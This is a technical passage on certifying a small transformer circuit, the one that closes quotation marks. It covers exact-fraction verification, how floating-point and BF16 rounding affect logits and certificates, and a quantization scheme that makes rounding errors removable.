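Somani's verifier for the quote-closing circuit works with exact fractions, so its arithmetic has no rounding error. Converting the weights to fractions need not add any, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction. PyTorch still rounds when it runs the circuit, and Somani found that its logits for the quotation marks differed from the exact ones by at most $1.11 \times 10^{-8}$.

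This is a measurement, and Somani lists it separately from the verified properties. If it were a proven limit for the whole ball, the verifier would have to subtract $2.22 \times 10^{-8}$ from each margin. The smallest exact radius, 0.01515, is well above the certified 0.01, so the subtraction could invalidate the certificate only if the ℓ1 norm of the difference between the two marks' readout vectors were below about $4 \times 10^{-6}$, which would make the vectors nearly identical. Rounding is therefore very unlikely to matter for this circuit, but Somani notes that the check doesn't prove agreement with every hardware implementation.

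Comparing two versions of a model at low precision can be misleading. Somani replaced layer normalization with fixed linear maps, then merged these maps into the neighboring weights. The merge shouldn't change the model's output, but a first comparison in BF16 showed a large discrepancy because the two versions rounded at different points. When Somani repeated the merge in 64-bit arithmetic and compared the results in 32-bit, the logits differed by at most $6.58 \times 10^{-5}$, and both versions always ranked the same token first.

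The discrepancy was weak evidence about whether the merge was correct, but anyone who ran the model in BF16 would get rounding errors of that size. A certificate for such a deployment would need to allow for BF16 rounding errors. If the deployed model also stores its weights in BF16, the verifier should analyze those rounded weights, since they define a slightly different function.

Jia and Rinard suggest designing the network so that rounding errors can be removed. If all activations are multiples of one step size and all weights are multiples of another, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If that product is 0.01 and the accumulated error always stays below 0.005, rounding each sum to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result on any hardware. Softmax weights aren't naturally multiples of a fixed step, so a transformer would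 need a modified form of attention to use this method throughout.
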